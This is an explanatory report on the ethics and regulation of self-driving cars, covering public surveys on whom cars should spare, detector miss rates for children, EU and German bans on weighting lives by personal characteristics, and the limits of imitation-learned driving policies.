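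The two methods also differ in that people judge a particular collision in the Moral Machine, whereas Bigman and Gray asked them for a general rule. Someone might choose to save a girl in one collision and still not want manufacturers to program every car to prefer girls. Bigman and Gray make this point with race. A forced choice between a Black and a White pedestrian might reveal bias, but it would not show that people want to share the road with racist cars.

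Asking about attributes one at a time has a drawback too, because it does not show what people would give up for equal treatment. In a third study, 993 participants chose between a car that considered only features such as the number of people and one that also considered personal features such as age, sex and status, and 89.9% preferred the first. A participant who wanted the car to consider age but not sex or status could not choose that option.

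Together, these results are good evidence that people in the United States and Britain do not want cars to rank lives by sex or social status. The evidence on age is mixed. Most people accept equal treatment when offered it in words, but Moral Machine visitors favoured the young in their choices and on the sliders.

### When nobody is certain to die

Real driving mostly involves small risks of harm. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked participants to program their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians, and varied how likely each side was to be injured. Most chose to save the pedestrians, but the choice depended on the risks. According to Blumenthal (2021), in *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common?*, people became more willing to risk their own health as the danger to the pedestrians rose.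 In one condition, learning that peers had put themselves at risk also raised the share willing to do so from 30% to 50%.

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied a situation in which a collision was very unlikely rather than certain. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 small steps. The car was more likely to collide with whichever vehicle was closer, and a collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest total chance of a collision.

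Many participants moved the self-driving car out of the middle. When one car carried a single passenger and the other carried more, participants moved the self-driving car away from the fuller one, by about 2.2 steps on average for each additional passenger. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to reduce the chance of the crash that would kill more people. A planner that multiplied the probability of each crash by the number of deaths would also move away from the fuller car, though perhaps not by the same amount.

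Participants did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, shifting it about 1.6 steps per additional passenger, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up study, 92% of participants correctly said that the middle was safest for the car, so the earlier participants had probably understood that moving away from it added to their own risk. Krügel and Uhl may be right to suggest that the social dilemma is milder when the risks are small, but they asked where the car should drive, not whether people would buy it. People in the American surveys also approved of sacrificing themselves, but they were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them or to have the law require it to.

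This study also provides some of the little evidence on cyclists. With one cyclist on the right and a car with one passenger on the left, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room than they gave a car in the same place, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). When the car on the left had more passengers, participants moved closer to the cyclist, much as they would have moved closer to another car. Every collision in the scenarios was fatal, so a cyclist's greater fragility could not explain any extra room. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the lower risk cyclists impose on everyone else might explain it. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports similar preferences about risk among nearly 11,000 people in eight countries, again with no significant difference for cyclists.

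An engineer can't learn from any of this how much room people want a car to leave a cyclist on an ordinary street. To find out, researchers would have to use scenarios in which the same impact would bruise a car passenger but kill a cyclist. Such a study could also measure how much extra room people would give an elderly pedestrian because of the greater risk of serious injury.

### Judging the driver on an ordinary trip

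Researchers at North Carolina State University think trolley dilemmas leave out the everyday decisions that lead to crashes, such as speeding or running a red light. *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* (NC State, 2023) describes their alternative, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. According to the model, people judge driving by the driver's character and intentions, what the driver does, and what happens as a result. The team wrote seven virtual reality scenarios, each with eight versions to cover every combination of good or bad driver, deed and outcome.

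In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) presented written driving scenarios to 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one scenario, a parent is late driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up to get through before the light turns red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. Participants rated the parent's conduct from 1 to 10. A caring parent who stopped averaged 7.8, and an abusive parent who sped up averaged 2.9. A caring parent who sped up (4.6) and an abusive parent who stopped (4.7) scored almost the same.

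In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025), Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, said that philosophers of every school had reached the same conclusions and that the findings could therefore be generalised. The data do not support so strong a claim. The sample consisted mainly of philosophers in North America. Only 37 of them were in the group that put most emphasis on rules, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. A second scenario, in which a man drives a cat to an animal hospital, explained almost none of the variation in ratings.

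The deed mattered most in the team's 2025 study, but the order changed in *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026), for which Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues surveyed professional ethicists and members of the public using text, video and immersive simulations. The driver's character consistently had a strong effect on people's answers, while obeying the rules and avoiding a collision had less reliable effects.

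These experiments are more realistic than the Moral Machine, but they vary what kind of person is driving rather than who might be hit. The child in the car is the reason for hurrying. All the drivers were human. A self-driving car has no character, although Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may read something similar into the way it accelerates and brakes. If judgements of human drivers depend mainly on what kind of person is driving, they may be a poor guide to what people would accept from a self-driving car.

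### What people think the law says

Moral judgements can also change when people learn what the law requires. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, gave 952 American adults a story about a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads toward two cyclists. It can either hit them or swerve again into a ditch. It swerves into the ditch, and its owner, who is riding in the back, is seriously injured. Huang varied only what participants were told about the law.

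| What the law said | Sacrifice prohibited | Permissible | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

Participants judged whether the car's decision was morally prohibited, permissible or required. A law to minimise casualties increased the share who thought the sacrifice was required, and a law to protect passengers increased the share who thought it was prohibited. Yet in every group more than 80% accepted the decision. Participants answered a question about the law just before giving their moral judgement, so some may have guessed what the study was about, as Huang acknowledges.

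A law could therefore create some of the public support that later surveys find for it. The effect also makes the earlier surveys harder to interpret, because people who spared pedestrians crossing legally may have been expressing a moral view or repeating what they believed traffic law to be. Two-thirds of participants assigned some responsibility to the company that made the driving software and 43% to lawmakers, while only 11% named the software itself.

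### The evidence for each group

Huang's story is one of the few that include cyclists, but it puts two cyclists and only one passenger at risk, so people may have favoured the cyclists only because there were more of them. The evidence on the other people in the opening case has similar gaps.

| Who | What the surveys found | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Moral Machine visitors strongly favoured the young. About 80% of the participants in Bigman and Gray chose equal treatment for children and elderly people when they could. | Whether a car should leave more room for a child who may run out, or how people weigh their own child against one in the road |
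| Elderly people | Visitors spared them less often than the young, though the gap was smaller in the Eastern cluster. | Whether a car should take more care because the same impact would injure them more |
| Cyclists | Krügel and Uhl found a small, uncertain preference for giving them more room. In Huang's story, most people accepted injury to one passenger to protect two cyclists. | One cyclist against one pedestrian, or a cyclist's greater risk of injury |
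| Pedestrians | Visitors slightly preferred them to passengers. In Bonnefon and colleagues, 76% approved of sacrificing one passenger for ten pedestrians, and 23% for one. | How close a car may pass in ordinary traffic |
| Passengers | People approved of cars that would sacrifice passengers to save more lives, but were less willing to buy them, including when a relative was on board. | What taxi passengers would accept, or whether a child passenger's age matters |

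## What a car can detect about people, and what the law lets it use

Many people in these surveys wanted a car to spare the young, but the researchers had told them who was young. A car has to estimate age from its sensor data, often within a second. Developers routinely train cars to tell cyclists from pedestrians, but telling children from adults is harder. Published tests suggest that detection software misses children more often than adults. German and EU law forbid a car to rank lives by age in an unavoidable collision, even if it can detect age accurately. The EU regulation also requires cars to take account of how vulnerable people are, and manufacturers have to work out how to meet both requirements.

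### Telling people apart on the road

A detector is a neural network that finds objects in a camera image. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and gives the object a class, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car's software ignores any box whose score falls below a threshold. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer people but brakes more often for posters and shadows.

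A network can learn only the classes that people marked in its training images. The Waymo Open Dataset, which the company publishes for researchers, labels vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, but not people's ages. Cyclists have their own class because they move faster than people on foot and usually ride in the road, so the prediction software has to distinguish them from pedestrians. EU law groups road users similarly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's requirements for driverless vehicles, lists motorcycles, bicycles, scooters, wheelchair users and pedestrians among the things a car may have to detect, with no separate entry for children or elderly people.

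Height is the most obvious clue that someone is a child, but a single camera image does not show it directly. A 1.1-metre child at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres. Lidar helps because it measures distance. Height is less help in telling a twelve-year-old from a short adult, and almost no help in telling whether an adult is 40 or 80. To judge an adult's age, the software would have to rely on posture, walking speed or a cane, and it might need to track the person for several seconds.

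Software can also estimate age from faces, though not very precisely. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a system that looks for children at workplaces. On a set of African faces, its age estimates were wrong by 5.26 years on average, and by 4.64 years for children. In a pilot at an African site, it identified 48% of the children whose faces it could detect, and it did not work for the youngest children. Brightening the image lowered the estimates by between 0.8 and 1.8 years. The developers want people to treat a result as a lead for human investigation, never as evidence of age. Estimating age from a car would be harder, because a child who runs out from behind a van may not face the camera.

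Experts at a workshop reported by the University of York concluded that self-driving cars could not yet detect the characteristics that Britain's Equality Act protects, which include age and disability. They thought it better for a car to predict accurately where each person would go and avoid hitting anyone. Knowing a person's age could still improve that prediction, since a small child at the kerb may be more likely than an adult to run into the road.

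A car also has very little time to use the information. If its software needs three images, taken a tenth of a second apart, to classify a person as a child, a car going 25 mph travels about 3.4 metres in those 0.3 seconds. In the opening case the child appears 11 metres ahead, so waiting for that classification before braking would use up almost a third of the distance. A sensible design would brake at once for any person in the road. The person's age could affect how fast the car was going beforehand or what it does after it starts braking, but it could hardly affect the first response.

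### Children whom detectors miss

A car has to detect a person before it can work out that the person is a child. Researchers test detection with the miss rate, the share of pedestrians in a set of images that a detector fails to find. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the best detectors of the time were clearly worse at finding children than adults.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight more detectors and found that all of them also missed children significantly more often than adults. The result held across datasets. The average difference in miss rate was 20.14%. The wording suggests this means percentage points, in which case a detector that missed 25 of every 100 adults would miss about 45 of every 100 children. If it means a relative increase, the same detector would miss about 30 of every 100 children.

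Much of the gap between children and adults may come from size. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the children and the pedestrians whom every detector missed both tended to have small bounding boxes, none more than 400 pixels high. Suppose a detector needs a person to reach a certain height in the image, and first finds the 1.1-metre child at 20 metres. It would find an adult at 32 metres. A car moving at 25 mph covers the 12 metres between them in about a second, so it would detect the child about a second later than the adult. Size doesn't explain a failure to detect a child who steps out close to the car. At 11 metres the child looks as tall as an adult does at 17.5, which should be tall enough, but the van may still hide half of the child's body.

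Newer detectors may have narrowed the gap between children and adults, but published research does not seem to show it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detection methods, five of them designed for pedestrians, on one set of street images. It compared how well they detected people in different poses and people partly hidden from view, and checked whether any differences remained between people of similar size in the image. This could help explain why detectors miss a child half hidden by a van, but it does not show whether they now find children as reliably as adults. The paper still cites the higher miss rate for children as a known problem. There seems to be no comparable test for elderly people.

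These miss rates come from tests of research detectors, not from cars in commercial service. Research detectors often work on one picture at a time, while a car receives many pictures each second and may also have lidar and radar. If misses in successive pictures were independent, a detector that missed 45% of children and 25% of adults in one picture would miss about 1.8% of children and 0.1% of adults in five pictures in a row. Both rates would be small, but the rate for children would be almost nineteen times the rate for adults. Real misses are not independent, because a child who is half hidden in one picture is usually half hidden in the next, so the true rates would be higher.

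A car with such a detector would put children at greater risk even if its planner gave everyone the same moral weight. The planner's cost table would not show the problem. An inspector would need to compare how early the car detects children and adults on the same stretch of road.

### How often a "child" flag would be right

Suppose a car has detected every pedestrian, and a second piece of software flags those it classifies as children. It flags 80% of the children and, by mistake, 5% of the adults. Both figures are invented, and the first is well above the 48% in the child-labour pilot. If 10% of pedestrians are children, then 1,000 pedestrians include 100 children and 900 adults. The software flags 80 of the children and 45 of the adults, a total of 125 people, so 80/125 = 64% of those flagged are children. If it flagged only 48% of the children, that share would fall to about 52%.

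The answer changes with the street, even though the software stays the same:

| Share of pedestrians who are children | Chance that a flagged person is a child | Chance that an unflagged person is a child |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

These errors matter much less for a rule that tells the car to slow down near children than for one that tells it whom to hit. Slowing for an adult wrongly flagged as a child loses a few seconds. Passing an unflagged child at full speed is a more serious error. Suppose engineers judge that failing to slow for a child is 50 times as bad as slowing needlessly for an adult. The car should then slow whenever the chance that someone is a child exceeds about 2%. On the street where 10% of pedestrians are children, an unflagged person has a 2.3% chance of being a child, so the car should slow for everyone, as it should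 near a school. The flag changes what the car does only on the street where children are rare. Elsewhere, engineers could leave it out and set a lower speed for the whole street.

A rule that spares children in an unavoidable collision would depend on the flag much more. If a car on the middle street must hit one of two pedestrians, one flagged as a child and one not, it hits the unflagged person. If the software's errors are independent, the car spares a child and hits an adult about 63% of the time. In about 35% of cases both people are adults, and one was spared because the software wrongly flagged them. In a little under 1% the car hits a child and spares an adult. An engineer who firmly believed that children should come first might still accept those odds, but no one defends letting a software error decide which of two adults dies.

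### Who is in the car

Cars already collect some information about their passengers. Many have a weight sensor that switches off the front passenger airbag when a child sits there, and sensors that check whether people have fastened their belts. Child-presence detection systems use radar or a camera to look for small movements, such as breathing, after the driver has parked, and sound a warning if someone has left a child behind. The UN's experts on passenger protection have put children left in vehicles on their agenda for December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A taxi operator may also know a passenger's age from the account used to book the ride.

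Driverless cars may also have cabin cameras, and the law sometimes requires them. Under the European Commission's regulation, a car whose safety design relies on a remote operator must have a view of the passenger space, because the operator may need to assess what is happening inside. The operator can, for example, request a stop, but may not drive the car. The regulation does not require the car's driving policy to use these images.

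There appears to be no public evidence that any car on the road passes a passenger's age or identity to the software that decides how it drives. A UN paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists assessing occupants and planning as separate uses, which leaves open whether planning could draw on the occupant assessment. Companies publish so little about their software that the lack of evidence is not conclusive. It would be technically easy for a company to make this connection, because a seat sensor can already detect that a child is probably on board. But a parent's partiality depends on whose child it is, which a sensor could not detect.

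Passengers can affect how hard a car should brake or turn. In the absence of specific traffic rules, the EU regulation limits acceleration in vehicles designed for standing or unrestrained passengers to 2.4 metres per second squared, counting braking and turning together, because harder braking could throw people over. At that rate a vehicle going 25 mph needs at least 26 metres to stop, compared with about 9 metres of braking for Waymo's model driver. The regulation allows for emergencies in which a vehicle may need to exceed the limit. The limit takes account of how vulnerable passengers are, but it is based on what the vehicle was built to carry rather than who is on board. A car could use a seat sensor to brake more gently when an unbelted child is on board, and still brake fully for a child in the road.

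### The ban on weighing people

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people by personal features (age, sex, and physical or mental constitution) in an unavoidable accident. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rule, people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

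The commission's rules were only advice, but in 2021 Germany wrote part of the ninth rule into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and that puts human life above everything else. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh them differently because of personal characteristics. The section does not expressly mention the commission's examples of these characteristics, such as age and physical constitution.

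The EU adopted very similar wording a year later. Under the European Commission's regulation, where a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". A second clause forbids the car to put the lives of people inside it above the lives of those outside. These clauses are part of the EU's type-approval rules, under which authorities check a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it.

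The first clause would stop a manufacturer from programming in the preference for the young found in the Moral Machine experiment. The second would stop the car from protecting the child in the back seat at the cyclist's expense, as a parent might. It would also rule out the choice that tempted buyers in the American surveys. But it doesn't forbid a car to put the people outside first, and the first clause probably doesn't either, because it would be a stretch to call being a passenger a personal characteristic.

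The EU regulation covers only automated parking and driverless vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or along a set route. Under the small-series scheme, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting that limit for automated parking and added technical requirements for such parking. It did not change the clauses on weighing people against each other.

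Fundamental rights could limit manufacturers even where no vehicle rule does. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), by researchers in law and engineering in Hungary, argues that people could use those rights to challenge software that gives lives different values. It also warns that a system may discriminate without anyone intending it to. A driving policy that copied the racial bias of the drivers in Portland would be an example.

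### Whether extra care for fragile people is still legal

The German and EU bans apply only when the car cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk. A car that slows down beside a parked van because a child might be behind it is acting well before that point. The European Commission's regulation requires this kind of anticipation, and mentions pedestrians and cyclists hidden from view. It also requires the car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving, which in Germany oblige drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, elderly people and people who need help. A driverless car in Germany therefore has to take more care around some people because of their age, or take that much care around everyone.

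The EU regulation is difficult to interpret when a collision is unavoidable. Directly after its two prohibitions, it says that the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. On a narrow reading, the ban on weighing personal characteristics only stops the car from valuing some lives above others, so it may still use age to estimate how badly an impact would hurt someone. On a broad reading, the car may not use age for any purpose once lives are at risk, because age is a personal characteristic. Vulnerability would then depend only on whether someone is on foot, on a bicycle or inside a car.

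An invented example shows how much the choice of reading could matter. A car must steer toward either an 80-year-old or a 30-year-old. It has a 20% chance of hitting the older person on one path and a 30% chance of hitting the younger on the other. At the car's speed, an impact would have a 30% chance of killing the older person and a 10% chance of killing the younger.

On the narrow reading, the risk of a death is 6% on the older person's path (a 20% chance of a collision × a 30% chance that it is fatal) and 3% on the younger person's (30% × 10%), so the car steers toward the younger person. On the broad reading, the planner has to use the same chance of death in a collision for both people, say 20%. It then calculates a 4% risk on the older person's path and 6% on the younger person's, so it steers toward the older person. The real risk of a death on that path is still 6%, twice the risk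 on the other path. The broad reading therefore can leave elderly people worse off, although it sounds more protective of them.

The younger person could still fairly object to the narrow reading. The car did not value her life less, but it chose her path because she was young, even though a collision was more likely there. The words "any weighting" support her objection. The ban also uses "shall", while the vulnerability clause uses only "should", so the ban should prevail if they conflict.

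Even so, the regulation's text supports the narrow reading better than the broad one. The vulnerability clause is one of the requirements for emergencies, and it would have little effect there if a car could never consider how badly someone might be hurt. The regulation also lists wheelchair users among the road users a car may have to detect, and using a wheelchair is closely tied to disability. The German commission's rule is harder to reconcile with weighing vulnerability in an unavoidable collision, because it refers to physical constitution, which seems to include frailty. Until a court or regulator decides, a cautious manufacturer would probably have its cars consider the type of road user but not age.

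### How anyone would check

The official guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), explains to manufacturers and authorities how to apply the regulation, but it doesn't cover the part about emergencies, which contains both the ban and the vulnerability clause. The guidance is also voluntary.

The ban is easiest to apply to a planner with a written table of weights. If an end-to-end system learned from human drivers to steer away from children more sharply than from adults, lawyers could disagree about whether it "provides for" a weighting. Testers could detect the difference by running pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in a pedestrian's age, but the results would not show whether the system gives more weight to harming a child or treats a child's movements as less predictable.

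Crash records would not help much either. The European Commission's regulation requires a car to record events such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre, along with the reason, time, position and software version. It does not require a record of how the car classified the people around it. A manufacturer may keep that information anyway, but investigators who had only the required data could not tell whether the car had identified someone as a child.

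A fleet could also meet the EU's overall safety standard while putting one group at greater risk. The regulation calls a risk unreasonable if the overall risk to passengers and other road users is higher than with a comparable human-driven vehicle. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible benchmark, though manufacturers may choose another. At an average of 20 mph, a fleet would cover 200 million miles in that time. With so few deaths expected, a company could meet the benchmark for years before anyone could tell from fatal crashes whether its cars were worse at protecting children.

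### Rules outside the EU

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026; Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can adopt into their own law.

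The UN regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement of the draft. They have six months to object, so the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Any country that objects will not be bound by it.

The UN approach relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer sets out its evidence that the vehicle is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a Japanese official's explanation to the forum in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with a pass mark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that the draft sets the standard at or above the level of a competent and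 careful human driver. That standard permits extra care around children, since a careful driver would take it, but it gives no clear answer for an unavoidable collision, where careful drivers may disagree or have no time to choose. Public summaries of the rules do not mention a ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, but a summary could easily omit a single clause.

Britain sets almost the same standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's ban on weighting, so any such rule would have to come from the principles or from other law. Careful driving in Britain already involves giving some weight to vulnerability. The Highway Code,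 the official guide for road users, describes children, older people and disabled people as particularly vulnerable pedestrians and explains why drivers should take more care near them.

China issued ethics guidelines for research on automated driving in 2025 and is also writing a binding national regulation. A Chinese official told a UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. She did not say whether a car may consider someone's age.

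The United States had not adopted the global rules when it asked the public about them in January. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, explains that a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting a new global rule, in whole or in part. A country that decides against adoption must give written notice of its reason. The agency asked whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing American safety standards and how it might affect innovation, but did not ask whether cars should be allowed to treat people differently by age.

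American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and no federal vehicle standard appears to forbid a car from prioritizing people by age. A company whose cars gave children priority in an unavoidable collision might therefore not break any vehicle rule, but it would have to defend that choice in court if a car killed an adult.

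## How a learned driving policy handles an event it has not met

Tesla trains its driving policy largely on recordings of people driving, and it presents this as a way to give a car human values. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes an October 2025 post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team. He wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", and that from human data "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value". His argument works best for small choices that drivers make every day and is much weaker for unexpected events, which are rare in the recordings. A policy also cannot learn from recordings how to respond to something they leave out, such as a child in the back seat.

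### The puddle and the oncoming lane

*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk given the same month, showed a Tesla on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. The car used the oncoming lane, which was clearly empty, to drive around the water. To program this behaviour by hand, engineers would have to weigh the unpleasantness of the puddle against the risk of a head-on collision, and the answer would change with how far ahead the car could see. Elluswamy gave braking as another example, since braking early is slow, braking late is uncomfortable, and the right moment depends on the speed and the situation.

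Engineers can write such a comparison down, as in the Google patent, which assigns a magnitude of 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle. If driving through the puddle had a penalty of 1, chosen for illustration, the car should enter the other lane only when the chance of being hit was below 1 in 20,000. But engineers would need a penalty for every kind of puddle, pothole and animal. Elluswamy also showed a car that waited for the last of several chickens to cross, and another that backed away from some geese because they were staying where they were.

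Elluswamy (2026) repeated the argument in June, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. In his view, driving is full of tiny value judgements that are very hard to code, though he said people joke that they are a professor's invention. He also showed a new case, in which cyclists fell into the path of a driverless Tesla taxi and the car swerved around them.

A Tesla executive chose these clips, so they show what the software can do but not how often it does it. The puddle is also an easy case because nearly every driver would make the same choice, the recordings probably contain thousands of similar scenes, and nobody gets hurt either way. A policy could learn to handle such scenes without learning anything about how to weigh harm to a cyclist against harm to a child.

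### What imitation rewards

In imitation learning, a loss function measures how far the policy's actions are from those of the recorded drivers. A common one is the average squared error:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (policy's action − driver's action)²

N is the number of recorded moments, and Σ is the sum over them. If a driver braked at 6 metres per second squared and the policy would have braked at 4, that moment adds the squared difference, 4, to the sum. If the policy would have braked at 5.5, the moment adds 0.25. Many systems predict a whole path instead of a single action and use other measures of distance, but they are still trained to stay close to what the driver did.

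The loss formula doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so an error of the same size adds the same amount to the loss on an empty road as in front of a child. Rare scenes also barely affect the average loss. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched almost 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare and difficult scenes, and only about 0.03% of the driving qualified. Suppose a policy's squared error is 0.01 in ordinary driving and 4 in those scenes. Its average loss is then about 0.011, compared with 0.01 if it handled those scenes as well as ordinary driving.

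Small errors can also build up. Drivers usually stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted half a metre toward the parked vehicles. If the car drifts that far, the policy has little to copy, and its next action is likely to be worse, which takes the car still further from anything in the recordings.

A simple model shows how quickly mistakes add up when a policy cannot recover from them. Suppose a policy acts ten times a second and has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step. Over ten seconds, or 100 steps, it would go wrong for an average of 0.1 steps if it always recovered at once. If it never recovered, a mistake at the first step would spoil all 100 steps, a mistake at the second would spoil 99, and so on, for an average of about 5 spoiled steps. With an error rate ε and T steps, these averages are εT and, as long as mistakes are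 rare, roughly εT²/2, so doubling the length of the drive doubles the first and nearly quadruples the second.

Tests on recordings, called open-loop tests, hide this problem because the policy starts every step from the human driver's path. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine what it meets next. Elluswamy acknowledged in 2025 that a model trained on drivers' data can look amazing in open-loop tests and still not drive well.

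A policy can also match the drivers for the wrong reason. In 2026 Elluswamy gave the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. A more common false clue is the car's own recent motion, since a car travelling at 25 mph is usually still doing so a moment later. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which extending a car's past movement, without any camera images, gave good results on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) report that about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes are driving straight or making ordinary turns, and that two models built for robots often copied the car's past path as its future one. In the opening case, a policy that relied on the car's recent motion would keep going at 25 mph, because nothing in that motion predicts the child.

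### The child whom the recording leaves out

Even a perfect imitator can copy only those differences between drivers that its inputs reveal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of recorded drivers have a child on board and brake at 8 metres per second squared when someone runs into the road, while the other 70% brake at 6. The recordings cover the road but not the cabin. Both groups' scenes look the same in the data, so the policy has to choose one braking rate, *a*, for all of them. Its average loss is:

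0.3 × (8 − a)² + 0.7 × (6 − a)²

This is smallest when a = 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6. The policy therefore brakes at 6.6 whether or not there is a child in the back, although no recorded driver braked at that rate. Adding more recordings of the same kind would not change this result.

From 25 mph, a car needs about 7.8 metres to stop at the parents' braking rate, 9.5 at the policy's and 10.4 at the other drivers'. If the person in the road is 9 metres away when the brakes take effect, the parents stop in time, the policy hits the person at 5 to 6 mph, and the other drivers do so at about 9 mph. Averaging has made the policy safer than most of the drivers it copied, but the policy does not reproduce the parents' harder braking.

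Averaging drivers' steering can produce a path worse than any of theirs. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. Newer policies avoid this by predicting several paths and how likely each one is. In the braking example, such a policy would learn that 30% of drivers brake at 8. It might then brake at 8 in 30% of emergencies, but it would do so no more often with a child on board.

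Clues outside the car could restore part of the difference. If 80% of the drivers near a school at half past eight have a child with them, the policy's average there rises to 7.6. Braking this way is useful near a school, but it doesn't reflect concern for a passenger, because an empty taxi would brake just as hard there.

To copy the parents properly, developers would need to know who was in each seat during each recorded emergency, and the policy would need the same kind of information whenever it drove. The dataset that Xu and colleagues describe contains images from eight cameras around the car, the route, and the car's own motion. Elluswamy's 2026 list of inputs adds maps, audio and typed instructions, but does not mention the cabin.

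They would also need enough emergencies to compare. If braking rates typically vary by about 1.5 metres per second squared from one driver to another, and parents brake 0.5 harder on average, researchers would need about 140 emergencies with a child on board and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tesla's cars could supply that number quickly, since Teslarati reports that they generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. But researchers would have to match the emergencies by speed, distance and type of hazard. They would also have to account for when and where parents drive, or they could mistake the effects of different driving conditions for parental concern. The real difference may also be small or go the other way, since a parent might brake more gently to protect a child who is not wearing a belt.

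### Practising rare events in a simulator

Real driving includes too few cases of children running into the road, so developers also train policies in simulators. Tesla's simulator is a neural network that takes the recent camera images and the car's action, and generates the images that all eight cameras would record next. The driving policy then chooses another action, and the loop repeats. According to Elluswamy, this can continue for several minutes. Tesla can train the simulator on both good and bad driving because it only has to learn what follows from each action.

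This addresses the build-up of small errors, because the policy encounters the results of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. Engineers can also replay an old failure with new software. In an example from the 2025 talk, the original car had passed a little too close to a pedestrian, and the newer policy began to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. Engineers can also alter recorded scenes, for instance by making a vehicle that stayed in its lane cut across the Tesla's path.

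What the policy learns in the simulator depends on the reward. Elluswamy described letting the car drive for a very long time and checking that it does not collide with anything. In the braking example, if that reward included a large enough penalty for collisions, the policy would brake as hard as the tyres allow for anyone in the road, whoever was in the back seat, and would do better than the parents. But a reward that counts every collision equally would not teach the policy to hit a bin rather than a person. Engineers would have to add that preference themselves, and learning from drivers was supposed to replace such hand-written values.

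The simulator also has gaps, because it learned from recordings. Its simulated children run into the road as recorded children did, and few recordings show a child doing so. Nebot and Berrio Perez list reward design, simulation realism and computing cost as limits on how much this stage of training improves safety on real roads.

### Reasoning in words before acting

A driver who has never seen a mattress on a motorway can still work out how to respond. Several developers hope to give cars the same ability by having them produce a short explanation before choosing a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) attributes the poor performance of imitation learning in rare scenes partly to a limited understanding of causes.

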